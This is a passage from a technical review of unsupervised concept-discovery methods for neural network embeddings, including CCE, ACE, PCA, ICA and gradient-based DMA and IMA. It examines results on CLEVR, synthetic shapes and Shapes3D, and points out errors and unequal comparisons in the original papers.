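| ACE (k-means) | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 |
| Semi-NMF | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 |
| Concept Transformer | 4.929 | 0.545 | 4.348 |
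| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

On CLEVR, PCA drops from first to third of the four methods, just ahead of semi-NMF, because a component that points away from blue cannot help to rebuild a blue object. On CUB-sub, PCA has the best score of the four, although its cosines are the lowest. PCA is designed to capture the most variance, and the labels leave most of the variance in the bird embeddings unexplained. Random vectors rebuild almost nothing, so their score is close to the average length of an embedding. Comparing this score with the score for the class means suggests that colour and shape account for roughly 59% of the squared length of the CLEVR embeddings, compared with about 28% for the bird labels and 26% for topic and truth.

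Stein and colleagues repeated the CLEVR test with a vision transformer (ViT) and with ResNet-50, an older type of image network:

| Method | ViT: cosine | ViT: combinations | ResNet-50: cosine | ResNet-50: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PCA | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| ACE (k-means) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
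| Dictionary learning | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| CCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Random vectors | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

PCA again has the lowest cosine of the four and the best predictions. The other three have cosines of 0.67 to 0.70, just below the limit of 0.707 for pure composites. In the earlier version of the paper, the k-means vectors for the ViT have cosines of 0.41 to 0.47 with the colours and 0.88 to 0.97 with the shapes. These ranges include the values for the composites in the artificial example, 0.45 and 0.89.

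### How CCE finds one attribute at a time

CCE aims for right angles between attributes without requiring them within an attribute. To achieve this, CCE looks for a whole attribute at once, in a subspace of its own. The user chooses the number of attributes M, the number of concepts per attribute K, and the dimension S of each subspace. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with S random perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix P, and K provisional concept vectors.
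2. Project the embeddings onto these directions, which gives ZP, and group them with spherical k-means, a version of k-means that compares vectors by angle.
3. Hold the groups fixed and adjust P by a step of gradient ascent so that the groups become tighter and further apart.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then keep the K centres as one attribute.
5. Remove the subspace from the embeddings by replacing Z with Z − ZPPᵀ, and start again with the next attribute.

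Step 3 measures the separation of the groups by the silhouette score. Let p be a sample's average distance to the other members of its group and q its average distance to the nearest other group. The sample's silhouette is (q − p)/max(p, q), which is 1 if every group shrinks to a single point. Some subspaces separate the data well by accident, so Stein and colleagues add a second term. With L as the assignment of samples to groups, CCE maximises

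Sil(ZP, L) + Σₖ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ),

where Cₖ is the centre of group k inside the subspace and Ĉₖ is the mean of the same samples in the original space. The second term favours groups whose centres point in almost the same direction whether one computes them inside or outside the subspace.

In the artificial example, the colour plane and the shape plane are the only two-dimensional subspaces in which the nine objects fall on just three points, so both have a perfect silhouette. The relative lengths of the vectors don't matter, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the silhouette unchanged. Whichever plane CCE finds first, removing it leaves the other attribute intact. CCE therefore avoids both the composites and PCA's arbitrary axes.

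CCE came close to this ideal on CLEVR, with an average cosine of 0.992, an AUC of 1.000 for every colour and shape, and perfect predictions of combinations. Its small errors indicate that it found the shapes first. The three shapes have cosines of 1.000, while red, green and blue have 0.982, 0.999 and 0.973. If CCE finds the shapes first and removes their plane, each colour loses any part of its vector that lies in that plane. Based on the cosines between the class means, this loss should leave cosines of 0.98 for red, 1.00 for green and 0.98 for blue. The remaining error on CLEVR therefore seems to arise because CCE makes the attributes exactly perpendicular when they are only approximately so.

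### What CCE knew in advance

CCE had information about the concepts' structure that the other methods did not receive. On CLEVR, it looked for three attributes with three concepts each, which is one more attribute than the labels describe but the right number of concepts per attribute. On Truth-sub, it looked for groups of four, two and three, which include the right sizes for truth and topic. On CUB-sub, it looked for four groups of five. Stein and colleagues list these settings without explaining how they chose them. If they used the labels to choose them, CCE had some supervision that the baselines lacked.

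A fairer baseline for CLEVR would be k-means with the same information. In the artificial example, k-means with three clusters gives the three shapes. Removing the plane through the cluster centres and running k-means again gives the three colours, without learning a subspace. This procedure would probably do worse on real images, which also vary in ways the labels don't record. The comparison doesn't include it, so the published results can't be used to separate the benefit of learning subspaces from the benefit of knowing K and removing one attribute at a time.

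The ground truth may also favour CCE, because CCE's second term pulls each concept vector towards the mean of a group of embeddings, and the true vectors are also means of groups of embeddings. If CCE groups the red objects correctly, its vector will almost automatically have a cosine near 1 with the class mean. An experiment without this term supports the concern. The average cosine on CLEVR fell from 0.99 to 0.78, while the score for predicting combinations fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. The vectors remained almost as useful for most purposes, but they lost most of their lead over dictionary learning in cosine. ACE's k-means centres are also means, so the bias helps ACE too when a cluster happens to match a label.

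CCE's advantage is much smaller outside CLEVR. On CUB-sub, its cosine is 0.770, against 0.719 for ACE, and PCA predicts the combinations of colour and size better than CCE does (0.663 against 0.648). ACE is slightly better than CCE at predicting combinations on both CUB-sub and Truth-sub, but these differences are within the reported spread. The evidence for the paper's claim that existing methods usually fail to find concepts that combine, while CCE finds them, comes mainly from the coloured shapes.

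It is not clear whether any of the methods recovered the concept "true". In the earlier version of the paper, CCE's cosines with the three topics are 0.995 or more, but its cosine with "true" is 0.514. ACE has the highest cosine with "true", at 0.640, and dictionary learning has the lowest, at 0.322. The averages in that table match the ones reported in the same version. The published version has a different table, in which CCE's cosine with "true" is 0.90 and dictionary learning averages 0.89 over the four concepts. But the published version's main results give dictionary learning an average of only 0.686, so the newer table is hard to trust.

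Stein and colleagues also tested CCE on unbalanced data by removing 10% to 90% of the red images from CLEVR. As they removed more, CCE's vector for "red" moved away from the true one, and the cosine between the two fell to roughly 0.65 in the worst case. CCE probably had trouble identifying such a small group, since about 33 red images would remain after the removal of 90%. A shift in the overall mean is unlikely to be the cause, because in the artificial example, making red rarer changes the length of the red vector relative to the mean but not its direction. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the other methods, so the results don't show which method works best with rare concepts.

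CCE is also slow. These are the running times in seconds, where HAM is a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and News is a set of 18,846 newsgroup posts:

| Dataset | PCA | ACE | Semi-NMF | Dictionary learning | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.10 | 0.02 | 8.13 | 28.65 | 190.98 |
| CUB-sub | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.99 | 14.38 | 112.73 |
| Truth-sub | 0.16 | 0.06 | 29.83 | 43.36 | 316.45 |
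| HAM | 1.89 | 2.97 | 165.80 | 367.67 | 7,460.52 |
| News | 3.28 | 25.75 | 934.69 | 241.75 | 7,947.31 |

CCE takes two hours on HAM or News, which is manageable for a single analysis, but trying several values of K and M multiplies that time. The practical gain on these larger datasets was modest. When Stein and colleagues trained classifiers on the concept scores, CCE reached 76.5% accuracy at identifying bird species, compared with 75.8% for semi-NMF and 72.7% for PCA. On News, semi-NMF (62.2%) and PCA (62.0%) did slightly better than CCE (61.7%). A classifier can combine many scores, so it can do well with atoms that match no single concept.

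### Errors in the appendix

Some of the detailed tables contain errors that affect comparisons between the methods. The AUC table for CLEVR has two columns labelled "ACE" with different numbers. The earlier version of the paper labels the second one "ace-svm", which suggests a variant that fits a linear classifier to each cluster. The published AUC table for the ViT has only one ACE column, but its numbers are those of the variant. It lists AUCs of 0.61 to 0.74 for ACE on the three shapes, although k-means scored 1.000 on each in the earlier version.

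The AUC table for CUB-sub is even less reliable. Semi-NMF's AUCs are between 0.07 and 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while those of random vectors are between 0.72 and 0.93. Four of the rows probably contain cosines instead of AUCs. The rows for ACE, dictionary learning, semi-NMF and CCE average 0.724, 0.653, 0.117 and 0.750, and the earlier version reports average cosines of 0.724, 0.653, 0.116 and 0.749 for the same methods and dataset. PCA's row does not match its cosines and seems to contain real AUCs, so comparing it with those four rows may make PCA look far better than it was. If the row for random vectors also contains real AUCs, their average of 0.85 is not far below PCA's 0.89, so a high AUC on these 261 photographs is weak evidence for a method unless it is compared with random vectors.

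In the AUC table for Truth-sub, dictionary learning has 0.353 for "true", which would also be strange for the best of several atoms. These errors don't affect the average cosines, the predictions of combinations or the compositionality scores given above, which come from separate tables.

### Whether the concepts really add up

CCE relies on the assumption that a model represents a red sphere as the sum of "red" and "sphere". Stein and colleagues support it with the theorem about independent random vectors and a corollary, which claims that each combination's vector is approximately a weighted sum of its two concept vectors. The corollary doesn't follow for a fixed number of concepts. Nine independent random vectors have nine independent parts. One is the overall mean, two describe differences between colours, two describe differences between shapes, and four describe what is left over for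 each combination after adding its colour and its shape. Statisticians call this last part the interaction. After centring, the expected share of the variance that belongs to the interaction is

(3 − 1)(3 − 1) / (3·3 − 1) = 4/8,

or one half. With ten colours and ten shapes it would be 81/99, or 82%, so the sum becomes a worse approximation as the number of concepts grows.

In high dimensions, a centred random vector for "red sphere" has a cosine of 0.5 with the mean of the red combinations and 0.5 with the mean of the spheres. The squares of these cosines add up to 0.5, but they would add up to 1 if the red sphere's vector were exactly the sum of two perpendicular concept vectors. The proof of the corollary correctly shows that the combination is related to both of its concepts, but it doesn't show that they make up the whole vector.

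Predicting combinations can't settle the matter either. With nine random vectors, a red sphere would score 0.5 for both "red" and "sphere", a red cube 0.5 and −0.25, a green sphere −0.25 and 0.5, and a green cube −0.25 for both. The sum of the two scores is highest for the red sphere, so a linear model would predict it perfectly. Stein and colleagues take the perfect result of the class means on CLEVR as evidence that CLIP composes its concepts, but vectors with no additive structure would give the same result.

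The cosines in the earlier version of the paper are better evidence, and they favour additivity on CLEVR. The mean embeddings of the nine combinations have an average cosine of 0.82 with the nearest of CCE's vectors, presumably the ones for their shapes. The k-means centres, most of which are nearly identical to those combinations, have an average best cosine of 0.61 with the colours. The squares of these two numbers sum to 1.04, close to the 1 that additive concepts require and far from the 0.5 of random vectors. This is a rough estimate, since the best-match cosines are slightly too high and the colours and shapes are not exactly perpendicular. It also uses averages over many images, which remove most of the variation between individual red spheres.

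Whether a model represents concepts additively may depend on its training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that models develop additive concepts when their training data covers more of the possible combinations. It also proves that, once a model has this structure, two examples per concept are enough for perfect generalisation to new combinations. Simple colours and shapes are an easy case because they occur together in almost every combination. A method that recovers them from CLIP may do much worse on concepts that appear in only a few combinations in CLIP's training data.

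## Synthetic images with fifteen known shapes: the full ACE pipeline tested

Stein and colleagues tested only ACE's k-means step, on embeddings of whole images. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the full pipeline, including image segmentation and TCAV ranking. They used synthetic images and knew which shapes each image contained and which shapes the classifier needed. ACE recovered about three of the five relevant shapes, fewer than PCA or plain k-means.

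### Five shapes that matter and ten that do not

The images could contain up to fifteen shapes, such as a cross. Each shape appeared with probability one half, independently of the others, in one of seven random colours and at a random position where it touched no other shape. Every image also had fifteen yes-or-no labels, which depended only on shapes 1 to 5:

| Kind of rule | Labels |
|---|---|
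| One shape | 3 |
| Any of several | 2 or 3 or 4; 2 or 5; 1 or 4 or 5 |
| "And" with "or" | (2 and 3) or (4 and 5); (1 and 5) or 2 |
| With "not" | not (1 and 3), or 4; not (1 or 4), or 5; neither 3 nor 5; neither (1 and 5) nor 4 |
| Exactly one of two | 2, 3 (used twice); 4, 5; (2 and 3), 5; (1 and 2), 4 |

Under the rules, the labels always show whether shapes 2 to 5 are present. In seven images out of eight, they also show whether shape 1 is present. The exceptions are images with shape 4 but neither 2 nor 5, where shape 1 affects no label. A classifier therefore needs all five shapes, but not the other ten or colour.

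The researchers trained a five-layer convolutional network on 48,000 images, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on another 12,000. They took embeddings from its last convolutional layer, one for each patch of an image, and used each method to find five directions. For PCA these were the first five components, and for k-means the means of five clusters. ACE formed fifteen clusters and kept five according to their TCAV scores. The researchers ran ACE once on patches and once on superpixels, the image segments that the original method uses, and called the second version ACE-SP.

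### How a direction was credited with a shape

In the human test, participants saw the ten patches nearest to a direction and chose the most common and coherent of the fifteen shapes. A method's score was the number of different relevant shapes a participant named. For example, the answers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5 earned three points. The 20 participants, all graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, each judged two methods, so each method had eight participants. Yeh and colleagues also counted how many of each participant's five answers agreed with the most common answer.

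The automated test used each direction c as a detector for each relevant shape v:

Match(c, v) = share of images where "maxₜ c·xₜ > e" agrees with "v is present".

xₜ is the embedding of patch t, and e is a threshold. The alignment score averages the best match for each of the five shapes and ignores signs, so a single PCA component can count as the best match for two shapes.

Because each shape appears in half of the images, guessing gives a match of 0.5. A method that detects n of the five shapes perfectly and guesses the rest has an alignment of 0.5 + 0.1n. The results were:

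| Method | Correct shapes (of 5) | Agreed answers (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, patches | 3.0 ± 0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE-SP | 2.75 ± 0.46 | 4.75 | not scored |
| PCA | 3.875 ± 0.35 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 ± 0.46 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 ± 0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The means and spreads determine the individual scores. With PCA, seven of the eight participants found four shapes and one found three. With k-means, six found four and two found three. This difference of one answer is too small to rank the methods. The spreads describe disagreement between people who judged the same five directions, so they don't measure how much a method would vary from run to run.

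Participants agreed almost completely about what ACE-SP found, although it missed at least two of the relevant shapes. They agreed least about what PCA found, but it found the most correct shapes of the four older methods. Ghorbani and colleagues evaluated ACE by whether people found its clusters coherent, and on these images that criterion would have ranked the methods incorrectly.

### Why ACE did worse than its own clustering step

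k-means did much better here than on the coloured shapes of the previous test, where it mostly returned combinations. Patches that show only one shape give k-means the benefit that segments are meant to give ACE.

ACE uses the same clustering and also has the TCAV scores, yet it found fewer shapes. One reason is that ACE can return the same shape twice, as Yeh and colleagues report for its second and fourth concepts. With fifteen clusters, k-means can split a shape whose embeddings vary a lot into two clusters. Their concept vectors then point in nearly the same direction and should receive similar TCAV scores, so ACE may keep both. Duplicates are less likely with only five clusters.

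The researchers also blame the TCAV score, which measures only whether a small step in a direction raises the score for a label. For example, half of the images with the label "exactly one of 2 and 3" contain shape 3 but not shape 2, and adding shape 2 to them would make the label false. The TCAV score for shape 2 could therefore be close to one half, as it might be for an irrelevant direction. But this can't be the whole explanation, since each of the five shapes also appears in a label that adding the shape can never make false, such as "1 or 4 or 5". Much depends on how the scores for the fifteen labels were combined into one ranking, which the description of the experiment doesn't specify.

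The ranking may not have helped. If ACE's clusters had matched the fifteen shapes exactly, a random choice of five would have included at least three relevant shapes 17% of the time, and four or more only 1.7% of the time. The results for PCA and k-means are therefore harder to attribute to chance. Neither method used the labels, but the network had been trained on them, and representing the other ten shapes strongly would have done little to improve its predictions. The relevant shapes probably account for most of the variance in its last layer.

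The small patches also help PCA. If two shapes never share a patch and each appears in a fraction p of patches, the correlation between their presences is −p/(1 − p). This is −½ for three equally common colours but only −0.02 for shapes that each appear in 2% of patches. The shapes therefore nearly satisfy PCA's requirement that concepts be uncorrelated. PCA still mixed some of them, and all ten patches nearest to its fifth component contained two shapes.

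The poor result for ACE-SP is more surprising, because separate coloured shapes should be easy to segment. If ACE-SP kept the three resolutions of the original ACE, the coarse segments may have contained several shapes and the fine ones only a corner of one. Enlarging a segment to the network's full input size would also have made its shape far bigger than any in the training images. Both explanations are guesses, since the experiment did not vary these steps.

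### The completeness objective

The method that found all five shapes searches for concepts that are sufficient to reproduce the classifier's predictions. It first takes the dot product of every patch embedding with every concept vector and sets small values to zero. A small network, g, turns these scores back into an embedding, and the remaining layers of the original classifier predict the labels from it. The completeness score is

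η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full classifier − accuracy of guessing).

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the classifier's accuracy. Training adjusts the concept vectors and g together to maximise the probability of the correct labels. Two further terms favour vectors that are close to their nearest patches and penalise vectors that are similar to each other.

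Like reconstruction error, completeness does not determine the individual directions. In an earlier formulation, Yeh and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the span of the concept vectors, and they note that any vectors with the same span are equally complete. A flexible g can similarly undo much of the mixing between concepts. The other two terms must therefore determine the individual vectors.

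They can do so here because a patch often shows one shape. If both colour and shape affected the labels, the patches nearest to a "red sphere" direction would all be red spheres, and the term for nearby patches would favour that direction too. The test did not require a method to separate two concepts within one patch.

The researchers also prove that PCA maximises a version of completeness under strict conditions, including that the later layers preserve all distances between embeddings. Real networks don't preserve these distances, and a small change in an embedding can greatly alter the prediction. PCA may therefore discard a low-variance direction that the prediction depends on.

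### An unequal comparison

The completeness objective uses the labels directly. The labels depend on exactly five of the fifteen shapes, and those five are the ground truth. A method that found all fifteen shapes perfectly but had to return five at random would score only 1.67 on average. ACE uses the labels to rank its clusters, while the labels affect PCA and k-means only through the trained network. As a test of discovery from embeddings alone, the comparison clearly favours the new method. But someone who wants to know what a classifier relies on can reasonably use its predictions, because they are always available.

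A fairer baseline would have used k-means with fifteen clusters and chosen the five centres with the highest joint completeness. There are only 3,003 possible sets of five. That comparison would have shown whether the new method's advantage came from learning better directions or from choosing the relevant ones.

The published ablation, a test with one component removed, doesn't answer this question. Completeness was much lower without the completeness objective, which shows that the objective raises the quantity it was designed to raise. But the researchers did not report how many shapes the reduced method found, so the two remaining terms might have recovered four, or even all five. Similarly, the full method scores highest in the plots of completeness against the number of concepts, but it was the only method trained to maximise completeness.

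The result does not seem to depend on careful tuning. Alignment stayed above 0.93 when the researchers varied the weights of the two additional terms from 0.05 to 0.3, while the best older method reached 0.876.

### From isolated shapes to photographs

Photographs lack several features that made this test easy. The shapes occurred independently, so the network saw every combination of the relevant five equally often, and training on fifteen labels encouraged it to represent each of them. Many real tasks provide far less information. Yeh and colleagues also applied their method to film reviews labelled positive or negative, where four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. A single direction from negative to positive might be enough for that task, so the high score is weak evidence that the four concepts are the right ones.

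In the NeurIPS reviews of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer raised similar doubts about the method's generality and the use of non-standard datasets, and asked for a human study on photographs. The published version included one, in which ten participants saw four patches from a concept and chose which of three other patches belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Each method received only 30 answers, so the new method's lead over k-means was four answers. The study also measured coherence rather than recovery, because nobody knew the correct concepts.

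For these photographs, which came from a collection covering 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues had to increase the weights of the method's two additional terms from 0.1 to 10. They removed 17 of the 70 extracted concepts as near-duplicates, so the penalty on similar vectors had not prevented duplication. ACE, however, might do better on photographs, since a network trained on objects of many sizes should cope better with enlarged segments.

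### Later evidence on ACE and faithfulness

Later work on the full ACE pipeline has asked whether a classifier uses the concepts that ACE finds, a property called faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues compared ACE with three methods based on NMF: ICE, CRAFT and their own FACE. They used a network called ResNet-34 with photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another image dataset. The deletion test removes concepts in order of importance and measures how far accuracy falls. The insertion test starts with no concepts and measures how quickly accuracy returns as the most important ones are added. Higher is better for both:

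| Test | ACE | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 0.691 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet, deletion | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO, insertion | 0.502 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO, deletion | 0.577 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |

Bhusal and colleagues describe ACE as substantially worse than the NMF methods on both tests. It is clearly last on insertion, but it beats ICE on deletion for ImageNet.

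These scores are weak evidence of whether a method has recovered the known concepts. A direction that combines two concepts, such as "red sphere", can be perfectly faithful, because removing it could ruin a classifier of red spheres. A method could also find the exact vector for one of the ten irrelevant shapes in the synthetic images, and that shape would still have no effect on the labels.

FACE also uses information about the task, much as the completeness objective does. It adds a penalty to NMF for any difference between the classifier's predictions on the original and reconstructed embeddings. The penalty's contribution is uncertain. The researchers report that a small penalty improved faithfulness, but in one of their ImageNet tests the average difference in predictions was 0.302 whether the penalty weight was 10⁻⁵ or a practically zero 10⁻²⁵. Every weight above 10⁻⁵ in that test increased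 the difference. The starting values had a much clearer effect. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with ones computed from the embeddings raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92.

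## 3D scenes whose factors are correlated: what happens when concepts occur together

The fifteen shapes in Yeh and colleagues' images occurred independently, but concepts in photographs rarely do. A bird's wing colour, for example, is often correlated with its head colour. Leemann and colleagues tested how such correlations affect concept discovery by making known factors of rendered scenes occur together more often. They compared PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) and two new methods on more than 300 embedding spaces. PCA did badly with or without correlation. ICA did well on several models when the factors were independent, but lost much of that advantage when they were correlated.

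### Six factors and a controlled correlation

The images came from Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered rooms that each contain one object. Six factors determine an image: the colours of the floor, the background and the object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. To correlate two factors z₁ and z₂, the researchers drew a large batch of images and resampled it with probabilities proportional to

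exp(−(z₁ − z₂)² / 2s²),

with both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller s keeps the two values closer together. If the factors are otherwise spread evenly over their range, this formula gives a correlation of about 0.40 at s = 0.4, 0.77 at s = 0.2 and 0.94 at s = 0.1.

The researchers trained the models and ran the discovery methods on images whose factors were correlated, but computed the scores on images in which every combination of factors was equally common. If they had scored on the correlated images, a direction that represents only floor colour would also have predicted background colour, and the score would have wrongly counted it as a mixture.

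Using known factors also avoids the shift that correlation causes in class means. Suppose that in the artificial example, with a = 1 and b = 2, 80% of red objects are spheres, 80% of green ones are cubes and 80% of blue ones are cylinders, with the rest of each color split evenly between the other two shapes. The mean of the red objects is (1, 0, 1.4, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true red vector.

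### Independent component analysis

ICA looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, which means that knowing one score provides no information about the others. This is stricter than PCA's requirement that scores be uncorrelated, but ICA doesn't need perpendicular concept vectors. The theorem that Leemann and colleagues adapt from Comon's work of 1994 has three conditions:

- The true scores are independent, and each of them varies.
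- At most one of them follows a normal distribution.
- No concept vector is a weighted sum of the others.

ICA then recovers the true scores up to order and scale.

A common way to compute ICA first rescales the embeddings so that their variance is 1 in every direction. If the true scores are independent, this makes the concept vectors perpendicular, leaving only a rotation to find. ICA finds this rotation by looking for directions in which the distribution of scores is furthest from normal, because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to normal than the individual quantities are.

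Two independent scores that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability show how this works. The variance is 1 along every direction in their plane, so PCA cannot choose between them. But the average fourth power of the projection at an angle θ from a true axis is

1 + sin² 2θ.

Kurtosis is 1 along the true axes and 2 halfway between them. If the two scores were normally distributed, it would be 3 at every angle, and ICA could not identify the true axes.

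On the nine coloured shapes, ICA can separate colour from shape even when a = b, where PCA may mix them. It can do so because, after rescaling, the average fourth power is 1.5 along any direction within the colour plane or the shape plane, and up to 2.25 along directions that mix the two. Since this average is the same in every direction within the colour plane, it cannot identify the true colours. The average third power does peak at all three colours, but standard ICA keeps its directions perpendicular after rescaling, so it could match at most one colour exactly.

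ICA's directions are also not necessarily concept vectors. If two concept vectors are 60 degrees apart, the direction that measures only the first concept must be perpendicular to the second vector, which puts it 30 degrees from the first. Its cosine similarity to the first vector is therefore only 0.87, even though the scores it produces are exactly right. Leemann and colleagues use DCI to evaluate the scores.

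### Concepts from the encoder's gradients

Their own two methods use the encoder's gradients instead of the statistics of the concepts. The gradients measure how much each number in the embedding changes when a pixel changes slightly. The methods are based on the idea that different factors tend to affect an image in separate ways. For example, changing the floor colour and changing the wall colour affect different pixels.

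Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that no two factors affect the same pixel in an image. It looks for combinations of the embedding's coordinates whose gradients also cover separate sets of pixels. For an image with two pixels, a floor of brightness f and a wall of brightness w, an encoder might output f + w and f − w. The gradients of these outputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so both outputs depend on both pixels. Half their sum has the gradient (1, 0) and half their difference has (0, 1), which separates floor from wall. The calculation would be the same even if bright floors almost always came with bright walls.

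Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) only requires the gradients to be perpendicular, so factors may affect the same pixels in different patterns. This suits factors such as the colour and position of a single object. But (1, 1) and (1, −1) are already perpendicular, so the mixed outputs in the two-pixel example would satisfy IMA. Ruling them out requires another image in which the encoder's relative sensitivity to the factors differs. If the encoder responded twice as strongly to the floor in that image, the gradients would be (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular.

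Leemann and colleagues proved that both criteria recover correlated concepts. The proofs assume that the embedding is a linear function of the true scores and that the encoder ignores any change to the image that no factor could cause. In practice, the methods average over many images. For DMA, let J be the table of gradients for one image, with a row for each coordinate of the embedding and a column for each pixel. The method takes the absolute values of MJ, scales each row to length one to get a matrix A, and adjusts M by gradient descent to minimise the average of

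‖AAᵀ − I‖².

This is zero when no two rows share a pixel. IMA omits the absolute values, so positive and negative products can cancel.

Results on two simple test datasets confirmed the theory. The first had three bars that changed shade and a fourth that moved up and down. DMA recovered all four factors perfectly, while IMA failed because the factors' relative effects never varied. The second had one bar that changed in colour, width and position. IMA succeeded on this dataset, but DMA failed because the three factors affect overlapping pixels.

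### Four kinds of autoencoder

The main experiment used four variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers towards independent normal distributions. The variants, from 2017 and 2018, were designed to represent each factor by one number, so the embedding's own coordinates, or raw axes, are a strong baseline.

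These are the average DCI scores over five training runs, with floor and background colour as the correlated pair:

| Model | s | Raw axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | no correlation | 0.650 | 0.357 | 0.674 | 0.556 | 0.690 |
| BetaVAE | 0.4 | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| BetaVAE | 0.2 | 0.666 | 0.287 | 0.394 | 0.638 | 0.645 |
| FactorVAE | no correlation | 0.651 | 0.484 | 0.390 | 0.666 | 0.385 |
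| FactorVAE | 0.4 | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| FactorVAE | 0.2 | 0.441 | 0.312 | 0.193 | 0.478 | 0.547 |
| BetaTCVAE | no correlation | 0.504 | 0.396 | 0.642 | 0.551 | 0.598 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.4 | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.2 | 0.580 | 0.341 | 0.516 | 0.548 | 0.629 |
| DipVAE | no correlation | 0.868 | 0.215 | 0.870 | 0.794 | 0.857 |
| DipVAE | 0.4 | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
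| DipVAE | 0.2 | 0.686 | 0.266 | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.717 |

Correlation lowers ICA's score the most, by an average of 0.20 over the four models between no correlation and s = 0.2. PCA's score falls by only 0.06. It has less room to fall because it is already low when the factors are independent, so correlation can't be the main reason PCA fails.

Equal variances are a more likely reason. PCA does worst on DipVAE, scoring 0.158 at s = 0.4, compared with 0.631 for the raw axes. DipVAE's training penalises correlations between the coordinates and differences in their variances. If the penalty works, the variances are nearly equal, and PCA can replace good axes with an almost random rotation of them. ICA scores almost the same as the raw axes on DipVAE, which suggests it leaves them nearly unchanged.

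ICA's advantage over PCA doesn't hold for FactorVAE, where ICA scores lower at every level of correlation, even when the factors are uncorrelated. FactorVAE's embeddings may be close to normally distributed, which would make it hard for ICA to separate their components, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

The raw axes don't steadily get worse as correlation increases. On BetaVAE they score 0.650 without correlation, 0.497 at s = 0.4 and 0.666 at s = 0.2. The researchers chose the best training settings separately for each model and correlation strength, which may explain part of this pattern. With only five runs per setting, some of it could be chance.

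Leemann and colleagues also correlated orientation with background colour and orientation with size at s = 0.4, making twelve cases in all. PCA scored below the raw axes in every case, and ICA beat them in only two. DMA had the highest score in eleven, but its average gain over the raw axes was just 0.05. They point out that DCI averages over all six factors, so a small gain can hide a large improvement for the correlated pair. In the twelfth case, FactorVAE with orientation and size correlated, the raw axes scored 0.712 and DMA 0.556.

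Scenes with normally distributed factors should be even harder for ICA. In these scenes, BetaVAE's raw axes and ICA both began to deteriorate once the correlation between floor and background colour passed 0.5. DMA and IMA stayed about 0.145 above the raw axes up to a correlation of 0.85, then lost this advantage. The model may have merged the two colours by then, in which case no method could separate them.

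### Other measures and real photographs

The ranking of PCA and ICA depends on the measure. ICA scored higher than PCA on DCI in nine of the twelve cases, but lower on SAP in all twelve. SAP measures how much better the best direction predicts each factor than the second-best direction does. ICA's SAP scores were as low as 0.003, which may be partly because ICA does not fix the scale of its outputs and the predictor used for SAP is sensitive to scale.

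DMA's advantage also disappeared on MPI3D-real, a dataset of photographs of a robot arm. The mutual information gap (MIG) is similar to SAP but measures how much information each direction provides about a factor. On MIG, DMA scored below the raw axes in all twelve combinations of model and correlated pair, and PCA scored highest of the five on FactorVAE for every pair. The arm and the object were blurred in the BetaVAE reconstructions that the researchers inspected, so that model's embeddings may lack much of the information about these factors.

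### A classifier without factor labels

VAEs are an unusual case because their training encourages separate factors. The researchers therefore also trained an ordinary image classifier with a six-dimensional embedding. It had to sort the Shapes3D images into eight classes, which depended on object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation, each reduced to two values. These are the DCI scores for different levels of correlation:

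| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

When the factors are uncorrelated, ICA scores much higher than the other methods. A classifier gathers its embeddings into clusters, so the concept scores are far from normally distributed, much like the scores of +1 and −1 earlier. At s = 0.2, ICA's score drops by more than half and falls below PCA's. DMA has the highest score, but its lead over PCA is only 0.019, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03.

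At s = 0.1, ICA partly recovers. Leemann and colleagues suggest that two factors so strongly correlated act almost as one, which leaves three nearly independent factors. PCA's score drops sharply, and its score and standard error exactly match those of the raw axes, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

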